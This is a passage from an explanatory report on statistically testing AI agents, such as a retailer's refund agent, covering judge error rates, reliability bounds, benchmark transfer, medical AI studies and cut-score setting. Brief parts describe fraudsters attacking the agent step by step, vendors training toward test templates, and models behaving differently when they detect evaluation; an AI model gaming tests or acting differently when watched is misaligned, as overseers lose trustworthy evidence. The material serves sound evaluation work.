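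If the highest acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, an agent exactly at that limit should draw flags on a share of tasks equal to

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

To pass, the agent must be flagged less often than this, by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the large sample and in both of the judge's rates:

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

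Here $n_J$ is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, $n_1$ is the number of outputs that people found wrong, and $n_0$ is the number they found correct. The factor 1.645 sets the risk of a false pass at about 5%.

Feng and colleagues tried the method in simulations and on three public datasets of toxic, hateful or unsafe text. It kept false passes at about 5%, and with an accurate judge it passed fit models considerably more often than a test using only the human grades. A competing method, prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's grades without modeling its two error rates, usually did even better. But modeling them lets testers see what kind of mistake the judge makes and whether it is good enough to use.

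For an agent that rarely errs, a large sample graded by the judge may be less useful than a small one checked by people. Suppose the retailer's limit is a 4% error rate. Staff check 300 of the agent's decisions and find 6 wrong. The judge flags 5 of those 6, and also 15 of the 294 correct ones. It then grades another 10,000 decisions. If the agent's error rate were exactly 4%, the judge would flag 8.2% of them, and the margin for uncertainty lowers the passing mark to 5.9%. If the true error rate were 2%, the judge would flag about 6.7%, so the agent would usually fail. Yet the 300 human-checked decisions alone give an upper bound of 3.9% on the error rate, which is below the limit, so the agent would pass.

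The judge makes the test worse because most of its flags are false alarms, and staff have measured their frequency on only 294 cases. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps. To meet it while still catching five in six wrong decisions, this judge would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 400 correct ones. The method also relies on a normal approximation that may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and the estimate of how many errors the judge misses rests on only 6 known errors. Choosing the best of several judges on the same human-graded set again raises the risk of false passes, so Feng and colleagues recommend choosing on a separate set or applying a Bonferroni correction.

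Judges that give scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts create a further problem at the cut score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below them. Correlation doesn't measure this difference in severity, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

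With a pass mark of 600, one harsh, inexpensive judge failed many essays that human graders had passed, and these false failures made up 56% of the whole set. Sunkavalli then corrected the judge's average severity using 100 human-graded essays. False failures fell to 10%, but false passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of essays. The correction removed its overall harshness but not its disagreements with human graders about particular essays. Grading each essay several times made the judge's scores more consistent but not reliably more accurate. The human scores came from online practice platforms and contain errors of their own, which may account for part of the 26%.

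Newer judges were not always closer to the human graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 points below them, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. A tester who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores drop by 133 points on the same essays. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed this change, as well as three of the other four version changes in the study. The remaining change, the smallest at 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays to detect.

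### Tasks with several steps

Some errors are serious only in combination. A fraudster might need the refund agent to accept a false identity, waive the receipt, raise the refund limit and redirect the payment. The retailer could test each step separately, starting from a prepared conversation in which the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose testers try each step 10 times and the agent refuses all 40 attempts.

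*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows, for tests of dangerous capabilities, that the strength of that result depends on what happens after a refusal. In these tests the AI agent attempts the harmful task, so 40 failures are reassuring. An attacker who has to start over after each failure needs four successes in a row, while one who keeps the progress already made can get them one at a time. If each attempt is one try at one step and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing all four steps within $B$ attempts is roughly $Bp^4$ in the first case and $(Bp)^4/24$ in the second, provided that success remains unlikely.

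At 97.5% confidence, the worst case consistent with the 40 failures is close to an 8.8% chance of success at each step. The chance of completing the task then stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation, but for only 10 if none does. For the retailer, an agent that records each concession on the customer's account is therefore much harder to approve than one that starts every conversation afresh.

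The calculation assumes that an attempt in real use, whatever came before it, is no more likely to succeed than one from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests do not check it. The assumption fails if the attacker learns from refusals. It also fails if some hidden condition, such as a badly configured customer account, makes every step easy at once, because the success chances can no longer be multiplied.

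### Extreme reliability

If a harm is severe enough, even a very low error rate may be too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

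*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-error formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

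Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record implies about the future. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it this chance of running another $t$ hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

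The chance of matching the past record is therefore one half. By the same rule, applied to tasks instead of hours, an agent with 300 error-free tests has about an even chance of settling its next 300 requests without error and a 1.5% chance of settling a month's 20,000 requests without error. It would need about 20,000 error-free tests to have an even chance of an error-free month.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, by Daniels and Tudor (2022), disputes the basis of such calculations, which treat software failures as random events like hardware breakdowns. It reports that many practicing engineers are also suspicious of this idea. Butler and Finelli had granted that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but argued that its errors occur unpredictably because its inputs do. This seems right for the refund agent, which doesn't choose its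 customers and may also decide the same request differently on different runs. But the argument requires the test inputs to arrive in the same proportions as real ones.

Butler and Finelli also acknowledged an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aircraft standard. Many office agents can also be tested quickly, because copies of them can work through archived requests in parallel, but grading the results can be expensive. To rule out a catastrophic payment error at a rate of one in a million, the retailer would need about 3 million error-free tasks. Running them at 25 cents each would cost $750,000, but having staff settle the right answer to each at $25 would cost $75 million. Testing is feasible only if a program can recognize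 the catastrophic error, for example by checking whether a payment exceeded the purchase price.

A second agent that checks the first offers less protection than multiplying their error rates suggests. If each errs on 1% of requests and they err independently, both will be wrong on one request in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 5% of requests are hard, and each agent errs independently on 20% of those and on none of the others. Each still has a 1% error rate, but both will be wrong on 0.2% of all requests, which is 20 times the earlier figure. To show that a particular pair does better, the retailer has to test the two agents together and count how often both fail.

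### Prior evidence and targeted tests

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), quotes Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion only for cases where failure-free driving is the sole evidence of safety. The replies to the argument all bring in something besides failure-free driving.

The retailer can also use what it already knows. Suppose an earlier version of the refund agent made 12 errors in 1,000 audited decisions. If the retailer ignores that record and starts with every error rate equally likely, its 95% upper bound for the new version is 3.9%. If it counts the old decisions as fully as the new ones, the bound is about 2.0%. Whether the new version meets a 3% limit therefore depends on how much of the old record applies. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and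 colleagues, 2025) handles disagreement over starting beliefs by calculating results for a whole set of them and reporting the range. It also weights each kind of task by how often it occurs in use. Its model treats tasks as independent, with the system's memory cleared between them. According to the paper, agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools need a different approach.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the retailer for less. It needs only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence, before testing, that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The method then assumes the least favorable distribution that fits this statement. If the retailer wants to conclude that the rate is no higher than 1%, the least favorable case puts the 80% exactly at 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. After $n$ error-free tasks, confidence in the conclusion is at least

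$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.999^n}{0.8 \times 0.999^n + 0.2 \times 0.99^n}$$

This reaches 95% at 173 tasks, compared with 299 without the prior belief. If the retailer had started with only 50% confidence, it would have needed 326, so a weak prior belief doesn't shorten the test. The reduction is also too small to make extreme reliability practical to test. Someone who starts out 80% confident that the error rate is at most one in 10 million, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most one in a million, still needs about 1.7 million error-free tasks. A short test would be enough only for someone who was already almost 95% confident.

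Littlewood and Strigini considered one possible source of that confidence, the record of the organization or method that produced the system. If ten earlier products all met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of meeting it. That figure assumes the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and the researchers knew of no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are. They concluded that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically.

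Testers can also concentrate on the inputs where failure is most likely. Suppose the retailer knows that its agent can make a certain error only on gift-card purchases, which are 1% of requests. To show that the overall rate of this error is below 0.1%, testers need only show that it is below 10% on gift-card purchases, which takes 29 error-free tasks. A random sample of all requests would need 2,995. The smaller sample is enough only if the error cannot occur on other requests.

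Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, developed a way to find such regions without knowing them in advance. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers, and tested three small language models. Failures clustered heavily. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random versions, and in the next round it more often draws the values that appeared in failures. It weights each result by the input's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling, so that the extra failures don't inflate the estimate. Some of the sampling always stays uniform, in case failures occur elsewhere.

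In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. Most reductions were far smaller, commonly between 2 and 17 times, and some were close to nothing. They were largest when failures were rare and concentrated, and when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over many answers to the same problem, which removed scattered errors. An agent that handles each request only once would still make those errors. The method also requires inputs that vary along known dimensions, a known probability for each value, and an automatic way to check answers. Refund requests generated from item forms might meet these requirements, but messages written by customers would not.

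Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with automated proof to test ordinary programs. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of those it receives. A solver proves that the other 99.43% are safe, and the tester samples only from the remainder, where each run is 176 times as informative. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The solver must be able to analyze the program's branches, so the method cannot be applied to the language model inside the refund agent. The retailer could still use it on the ordinary code around the model, for example to prove that no payment can exceed the purchase price, although the agent could still pay refunds that customers don't deserve.

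## Why a good score may not extend to real work

The upper bounds calculated so far apply to tasks of the kind the testers used. Real requests may be different, in which case the error rate in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} = p_{\text{test}} + \delta$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is the agent's error rate over all tasks of the tested kind and $\delta$ is the difference that real conditions make. Extrapolating from the test to real use takes a judgment about $\delta$, and a longer test reduces only the uncertainty about $p_{\text{test}}$.

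In the earlier example of customers who answer a refusal with a new story, $\delta$ is 3 percentage points and the error rate in use is 5%. The upper bound is 3.9% after 300 archived requests and 2.5% after 3,000, both below the error rate in use. The longer test makes the retailer more confident in a figure that doesn't apply to live customers.

### Which properties carry over

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying problem in 1955. Suppose every emerald examined before some time *t* was green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented another property, *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* was therefore grue as well as green. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after *t* will be blue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green"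 and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, so choosing between them requires something besides the observations. A property is *projectible* if we are justified in extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Reynolds applies the riddle to benchmarks. The refund agent's 294 correct decisions fit the description "settles refund requests correctly", but they also fit "settles refund requests correctly when the customer cannot reply" and "settles requests correctly when they resemble last year's". All three descriptions imply the same results on the test but different results with next month's customers. Testing the agent on another 3,000 archived requests would not help the retailer choose between them.

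Goodman argued that a property is projectible if people have projected it successfully in the past. This helps little with a new kind of agent, which has almost no such history. Reynolds points to four kinds of evidence instead of a single criterion. Testers can sample the real cases directly. They can change one suspect condition, for example by letting the customer reply, and see whether the results change. They can use their knowledge of the work to judge which differences are likely to matter. And they can repeat the test at another site, in a later period or with a new family of tasks.

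### From several domains to general competence

A developer might argue that its agent does well in so many fields that it must be generally competent, and so fit for refunds too. Reynolds, writing in July 2026, rejects this kind of inference. The argument runs as follows:

1. A generally capable system would get high scores in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning.
2. A system with narrower abilities could get the same scores if its success depended on conditions common to all the tests, such as familiar formats, overlap with training material, fixed inputs, short tasks, and no tools or users to deal with.
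3. These two explanations agree about the test results and disagree about work under other conditions.
4. Counting domains therefore cannot decide between them. Testers have to vary the suspect conditions or sample the real work.
5. Separate studies might show that success carries over from benchmark mathematics to textbook problems, and from coding exercises to bug fixes in real projects. Each would support a conclusion about its own target, but together they would not cover arbitrary tasks, tasks that mix domains, later systems or new tools.
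6. General competence therefore does not follow from success in several domains, even if every one of the separate inferences is sound.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overstate. A good score in a new domain rules out some narrow explanations, such as that the system had only memorized legal questions, but not those that depend on conditions the new test shares with the old ones. A coding test with live users and changing tools would be much better evidence than a fifth multiple-choice examination.

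Behind the argument is the more general point that sound inferences may not combine. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the first followed by the second, and $\text{Warr}$ means that the evidence justifies an inference well enough for its intended use, then

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

One reason is that separate studies may leave out a step that the real work depends on. Reynolds imagines two studies. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in memos from a research tool built on that model. Neither study measures how often the tool misses a relevant case. If it fails to find a controlling case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective. Similarly,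 vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in responses to more than 17% of queries to two of them.

Inferences can also fail to combine when they do meet. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another shows that lawyers catch 80% of defects in the same drafts. The lawyers may be better at catching one system's mistakes than another's:

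| | Defective drafts per 100 | Share lawyers catch | Predicted to remain, using the 80% average | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring system | 20 | 95% | 4 | 1 |
| High-scoring system | 10 | 50% | 2 | 5 |

The low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while the high-scoring one mostly leaves cases out. Both studies are accurate, but combining their results ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

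### Correlated scores

One objection is that a model's abilities in different domains seem to be correlated. The research organization Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the equivalent factor in people typically accounts for 40% to 60%, so models look more general than people if judged by correlations alone.

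Comparing old models with new ones raises these correlations because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Krakauer compared models released within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contained just four models, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

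The reason benchmark scores correlate also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The analysis also found a weaker pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at agentic tasks but less so at vision and advanced mathematics. This is slight evidence for a contingent world. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders rarely know what training included. In a contingent world, the retailer could infer little from good scores elsewhere about a task that no developer had worked on.

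Correlation is the wrong quantity for a pass decision because it would stay the same if live customers raised every agent's error rate by the same amount. High scores on other tasks are a good reason to try an agent on refunds, but they don't establish its error rate on refunds. They also don't rule out the shared conditions in Reynolds's second premise, because the correlated scores all come from benchmarks.

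### Why a human examination can be short

A reactor operator can pass the written examination with 60 correct answers out of 75. If the questions were a random sample and nothing else were known about the operator, that score would be compatible with an error rate of about 29%. Licensing authorities can accept such a short examination because they know much more about the candidate.

Some of that knowledge is about people in general. People's scores on different mental tests correlate too, but psychologists have also compared those scores with results outside testing, and Krakauer cites research in which the general factor strongly predicts job performance. A medical examiner who asks about drug doses doesn't check whether the candidate can follow a frightened patient's account or notice that two records belong to different people, but candidates who know the doses have nearly always learned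 to do these things as well.

A doctor taking the final part of the US licensing examination has normally finished medical school and is already treating patients under supervision. Teachers and senior doctors have had years to notice weaknesses in that doctor's work that the examination would miss.

An AI system can pass the same examination without either kind of support. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that theories of human testing treat mistakes as random departures from a person's ability. This assumption is somewhat reasonable for people, but AI systems systematically violate it, because superficial changes in wording, formatting or context can shift their performance.

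### Medical examinations and real users

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether examination results predict how well AI does real work. Regulators there have already had to judge the question, as Utah did with a 500-case study from the developer Doctronic. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Each person read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each group gave 600 responses.

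Given the full scenarios directly, the models did very well at naming conditions. Much of that performance was lost in conversation:

| | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a model.

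The transcripts suggest how this happened. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. Two participants described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when the right condition appeared in a model's reply, participants often left it out of their answers.

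Examination questions did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-examination questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the score was above 80% while the participants' success rate was below 20%. Tests with a language model playing the patient predicted the failures little better. Where the simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A retailer that tests its agent on simulated customers could face the same problem.

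The experiment took place in 2024, and current models are far stronger. Its participants were also imagining symptoms, which may have made them less careful than real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for AMIE, a Google system designed to interview patients. AMIE questioned 100 adults before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. In 90% of cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

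That 90% can be compared with the 66% to 73% in the earlier study, since both measure what the system suggested, but not with the 34.5%, which measures what people concluded. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose primary language wasn't English. The patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced the final diagnoses. Despite these limitations, the study suggests that a system can avoid some of the losses Bean and colleagues observed by asking for missing information.

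The user's training matters as well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. The students could presumably judge which details to report and which suggestions to believe. If a system is permitted on the basis of tests with trained staff, those tests therefore give little assurance about how it will perform when the public uses it.

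A test can also make a system look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, using prompts that required a single-letter answer and allowed no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the four cases behind that figure. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompts, in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text, and in 21% when they answered the same message with a single letter. All the free-text failures recommended same-day care, which the scoring scale counted as less than an emergency.

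In a separate asthma case, the answer format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. A tester who tries only one format can't tell how much of the measured error rate comes from the format.

### Where test and use come apart

Models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use *contamination* to mean overestimating a system because it saw similar data in training. Suppose 180 of the retailer's 300 tasks came from a published collection and the agent had memorized their answers. If it made 6 errors on the other 120, its observed error rate would still be 2%, but its rate on unfamiliar requests would be about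 5%, or 1,000 wrong decisions a month. Testing on private archived requests avoids this problem, provided the developer has never had them.

A developer can also train toward a test without seeing its questions. Krakauer notes that AI companies optimize against known benchmarks. A vendor might, for example, train its agent on thousands of tasks generated from the retailer's item forms, the templates for its test questions. If the templates for damaged goods always include a photograph, the agent may learn to approve any request that has one. New tasks from the same templates would not reveal this, because they would also include photographs. The retailer would have to withhold some entire templates from the vendor and test on those.

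Real inputs differ from test inputs even when nobody is gaming the test. Jo and Wilson represent a system's result on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is its underlying ability on the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular wording $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, often chosen by its builders. The average score measures ability only if the wording effects cancel out, and running the same wording again cannot show whether they do.

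An average score can also hide changes in individual results. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The average score typically changed by less than 1 percentage point because gains and losses mostly canceled out, but results on individual questions changed by nearly 7 points on average. A retailer should therefore be cautious about assuming that the requests its agent settled correctly in the test are safe to leave to it.

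A change in the mix of requests is easier to handle if the retailer has kept a separate error rate for each kind of request. If requests over $500 rise from 5% to 15% of the work after Christmas, the overall error rate in the earlier example goes from 1.95% to 3.85%. The retailer can calculate the new rate in advance, but only for kinds of request it has already tested.

Dishonest customers make a test score an even less reliable guide to real work, because they choose requests that make the agent fail. Suppose a certain false story always works but appears in only one archived request in 10,000. A random test of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and at that frequency it would cause two wrong payments a month. If someone posts the story online and 500 customers copy it, the agent will make 500 wrong payments. The test's upper bound applies to the error rate among archived requests, so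 it doesn't limit errors once customers can make a rare request common. Testers need to search for such stories as an attacker would.

The agent's surroundings can change while the agent stays the same. If the order database starts showing the dispatch date where it used to show the delivery date, the agent may refuse returns that are still in time. In an invented case from Reynolds, a law firm tests a research tool and finds 1 defect in 200 reviewed memos of one kind. That result supports using the tool for such memos with the tested model and database index. The firm has no observations for a later model or index, so Reynolds classes the claim about those as unresolved, even if the product name stays the same. The terms of a permission then determine whether it still applies after an update.

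Recent models also often detect signs that they are being tested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

### Predicting success from task demands

Some researchers try to predict results on new tasks instead of assuming that the average will hold, because an average is a poor guide to individual tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A forecast based on that score would give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

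The method, called ADeLe, rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality* and *volume*. Atypicality is how unusual the task is, which helps to reveal success through memorization. Volume accounts for tasks that are harder only because they are longer. Ratings start at 0, for no demand, and have no fixed maximum, although the current rubrics group together all ratings of 5 or more. A language model applies the rubrics, so people don't have to rate thousands of tasks by hand.

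Testers measure a system by running it on tasks with known ratings and seeing how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives an ability level on each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds the second ability. For actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program, an *assessor*, to estimate the chance of success from a task's ratings and how easily someone could guess the answer.

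The test covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The assessor predicted individual results better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. This is evidence that some features of performance carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and that a description of a task's demands captures those features better than the task's wording does.

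An assessor can be better than other predictors and still not be accurate enough to replace a test, but it could help staff choose which requests to check. Suppose an assessor flagged 80% of the refund agent's 400 monthly mistakes and 10% of its correct decisions. Staff would have to check 2,280 requests a month, and 80 mistakes would go unflagged. Before relying on the assessor, the retailer would have to measure those rates on its own requests, because even the unfamiliar tasks in the study came from benchmarks. Demand ratings describe the question the system receives, so they wouldn't show that a customer had left out an important fact or that the order database was wrong.

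## How experts set a cut score

Measuring an agent's error rate doesn't determine how low the rate has to be. The retailer's limits of 3% and 4% in earlier examples were assumptions. A testing organization would choose such a limit through a *standard-setting study*, in which a panel of people who know the work follows a set procedure to recommend a cut score. A licensing board or other authority then adopts, adjusts or rejects the recommendation.

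*Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) quotes Michael Kane's distinction between a *performance standard*, the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a *passing score*, the point on the test's scale that represents it. The retailer's performance standard might be that an agent settles refunds as reliably as a clerk who has just stopped needing supervision. A study would turn that into a passing score, such as 290 correct out of 300. That score applies only to tasks of the same difficulty. Licensing examinations vary in difficulty from one version to the next, as California's Department of Consumer Affairs points out, so if the passing percentage were fixed, candidates who got a harder version would need more skill to pass.

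In the United States, the main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three associations of researchers and psychologists. The 1999 edition, as Cizek and colleagues quote it, asks a testing program to:

- document its reasons and procedures for setting the cut score;
- describe the judges' qualifications and training, how far they agreed, and how they may have influenced one another;
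- design the process so that judges can apply their knowledge and experience in a reasonable way;
- use data relating test scores to relevant outcomes, where feasible;
- report the measurement error near the cut score, and the percentage of candidates who would get the same result if tested twice.

An earlier edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing says that the passing level for licenses and similar credentials should depend on what acceptable performance in the job requires, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. A newer edition appeared in 2014, and in 2026 AERA and NCME, two of the three associations responsible for the Standards, were inviting comments on its revision.

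### Relative and absolute standards

The rule about numbers is aimed at *norm-referenced* standards, which judge candidates against one another, such as "pass the best 70%". *Standard setting* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006) applied another such standard to 78 medical students. It set the pass mark one standard deviation below the average, and 66 students (85%) passed. The same 66 would have passed if every student had scored ten points lower.

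*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a paper on a British examination for physicians, calls norm-referencing generally unacceptable when much depends on the result, partly because whether a candidate passes depends on who else took the test and the pass rate cannot respond to a change in the candidates' overall quality. A retailer that approved the best seven of ten agents would approve seven even if all ten made errors on a tenth of requests.

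A *criterion-referenced* standard passes every candidate who is good enough, whether that is all of them or none. Judges still need some idea of what candidates can do. Zieky and Perie note that nobody would require students to run a mile in three minutes, and they recommend showing judges real test results so they can check their expectations.

### Estimating how a borderline candidate would do

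Many criterion-referenced methods ask judges to imagine a *minimally competent candidate*, someone just good enough to pass. In 1954, Leo Nedelsky described this person as the "F-D student", on the line between a failing grade and the lowest passing one. California's Department of Consumer Affairs has panels list critical work behaviors that distinguish highly effective, minimally competent and ineffective candidates. An ineffective refund agent, for example, might pay anyone who attaches a photograph. A minimally competent one would check the claim against the order record but sometimes miss that the customer had made the same claim before. A highly effective one would usually notice the repeated claim.

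William Angoff published the best-known method in 1971, crediting it to Ledyard Tucker. For each question on the test, each judge decides whether a minimally competent candidate would answer correctly. The number of yeses is that judge's cut score. Angoff suggested in a footnote that judges could estimate a probability instead, and this became the usual version. Judges who find probabilities difficult can imagine 100 minimally competent candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly.

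Suppose three experienced refund supervisors do this for five tasks:

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in time, with receipt | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Return two days late | 95 | 97 | 96 | 96 |
| Item arrived broken, no photograph | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| One item from a discounted set | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Suspected false claim | 90 | 75 | 60 | 75 |
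| **Expected score out of 5** | **4.70** | **4.40** | **4.25** | **4.45** |

The cut score is 4.45 out of 5, or 89%. Each task is marked right or wrong, so an agent would need all five right to pass this test. On a test of 300 tasks with the same average estimate, it would need 267 right and could make 33 errors. Judge A's estimates alone would have allowed 18 errors, and judge C's would have allowed 45.

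In a *modified Angoff* study, the judges see one another's estimates, discuss the large differences and estimate again, often with data on how real candidates did. If judge A lowered their last estimate to 80 and judge C raised theirs to 70, the judges would be closer together but the cut score would stay at 4.45. Discussion can also change the cut score. In an example with 13 judges and ten questions in Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), the judges' average estimates ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and 63% to 79% in the second, while the overall average rose from 72.6% to 73.8%. According to *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, several studies have found that feedback and performance data before the final round make judges more consistent.

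An Angoff cut score is the score a borderline candidate should get on average, so such a candidate has about a 50% chance of passing. A retailer that considers an 11% error rate unfit, and wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with that rate, would have to apply the cut score to the upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate. On 300 tasks, that means allowing 23 errors instead of 33.

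The most serious doubt about the method is whether judges can imagine the borderline candidate. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education examined the method's use in a national assessment of American students. It concluded that the method was "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges struggled to form and keep a clear picture of a borderline student. Cizek notes that little research had yet tested these criticisms, and that other reviewers had rated the method the best or most practical of its kind.

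The difficulty is probably worse for agents, because judges can't assume, as they can with clerks, that one skill comes with another. To set a cut score for agents, an Angoff panel would need experience with both refunds and agents' mistakes, a written description of the borderline agent, and results from several real agents on each task.

### Sorting and ordering the tasks

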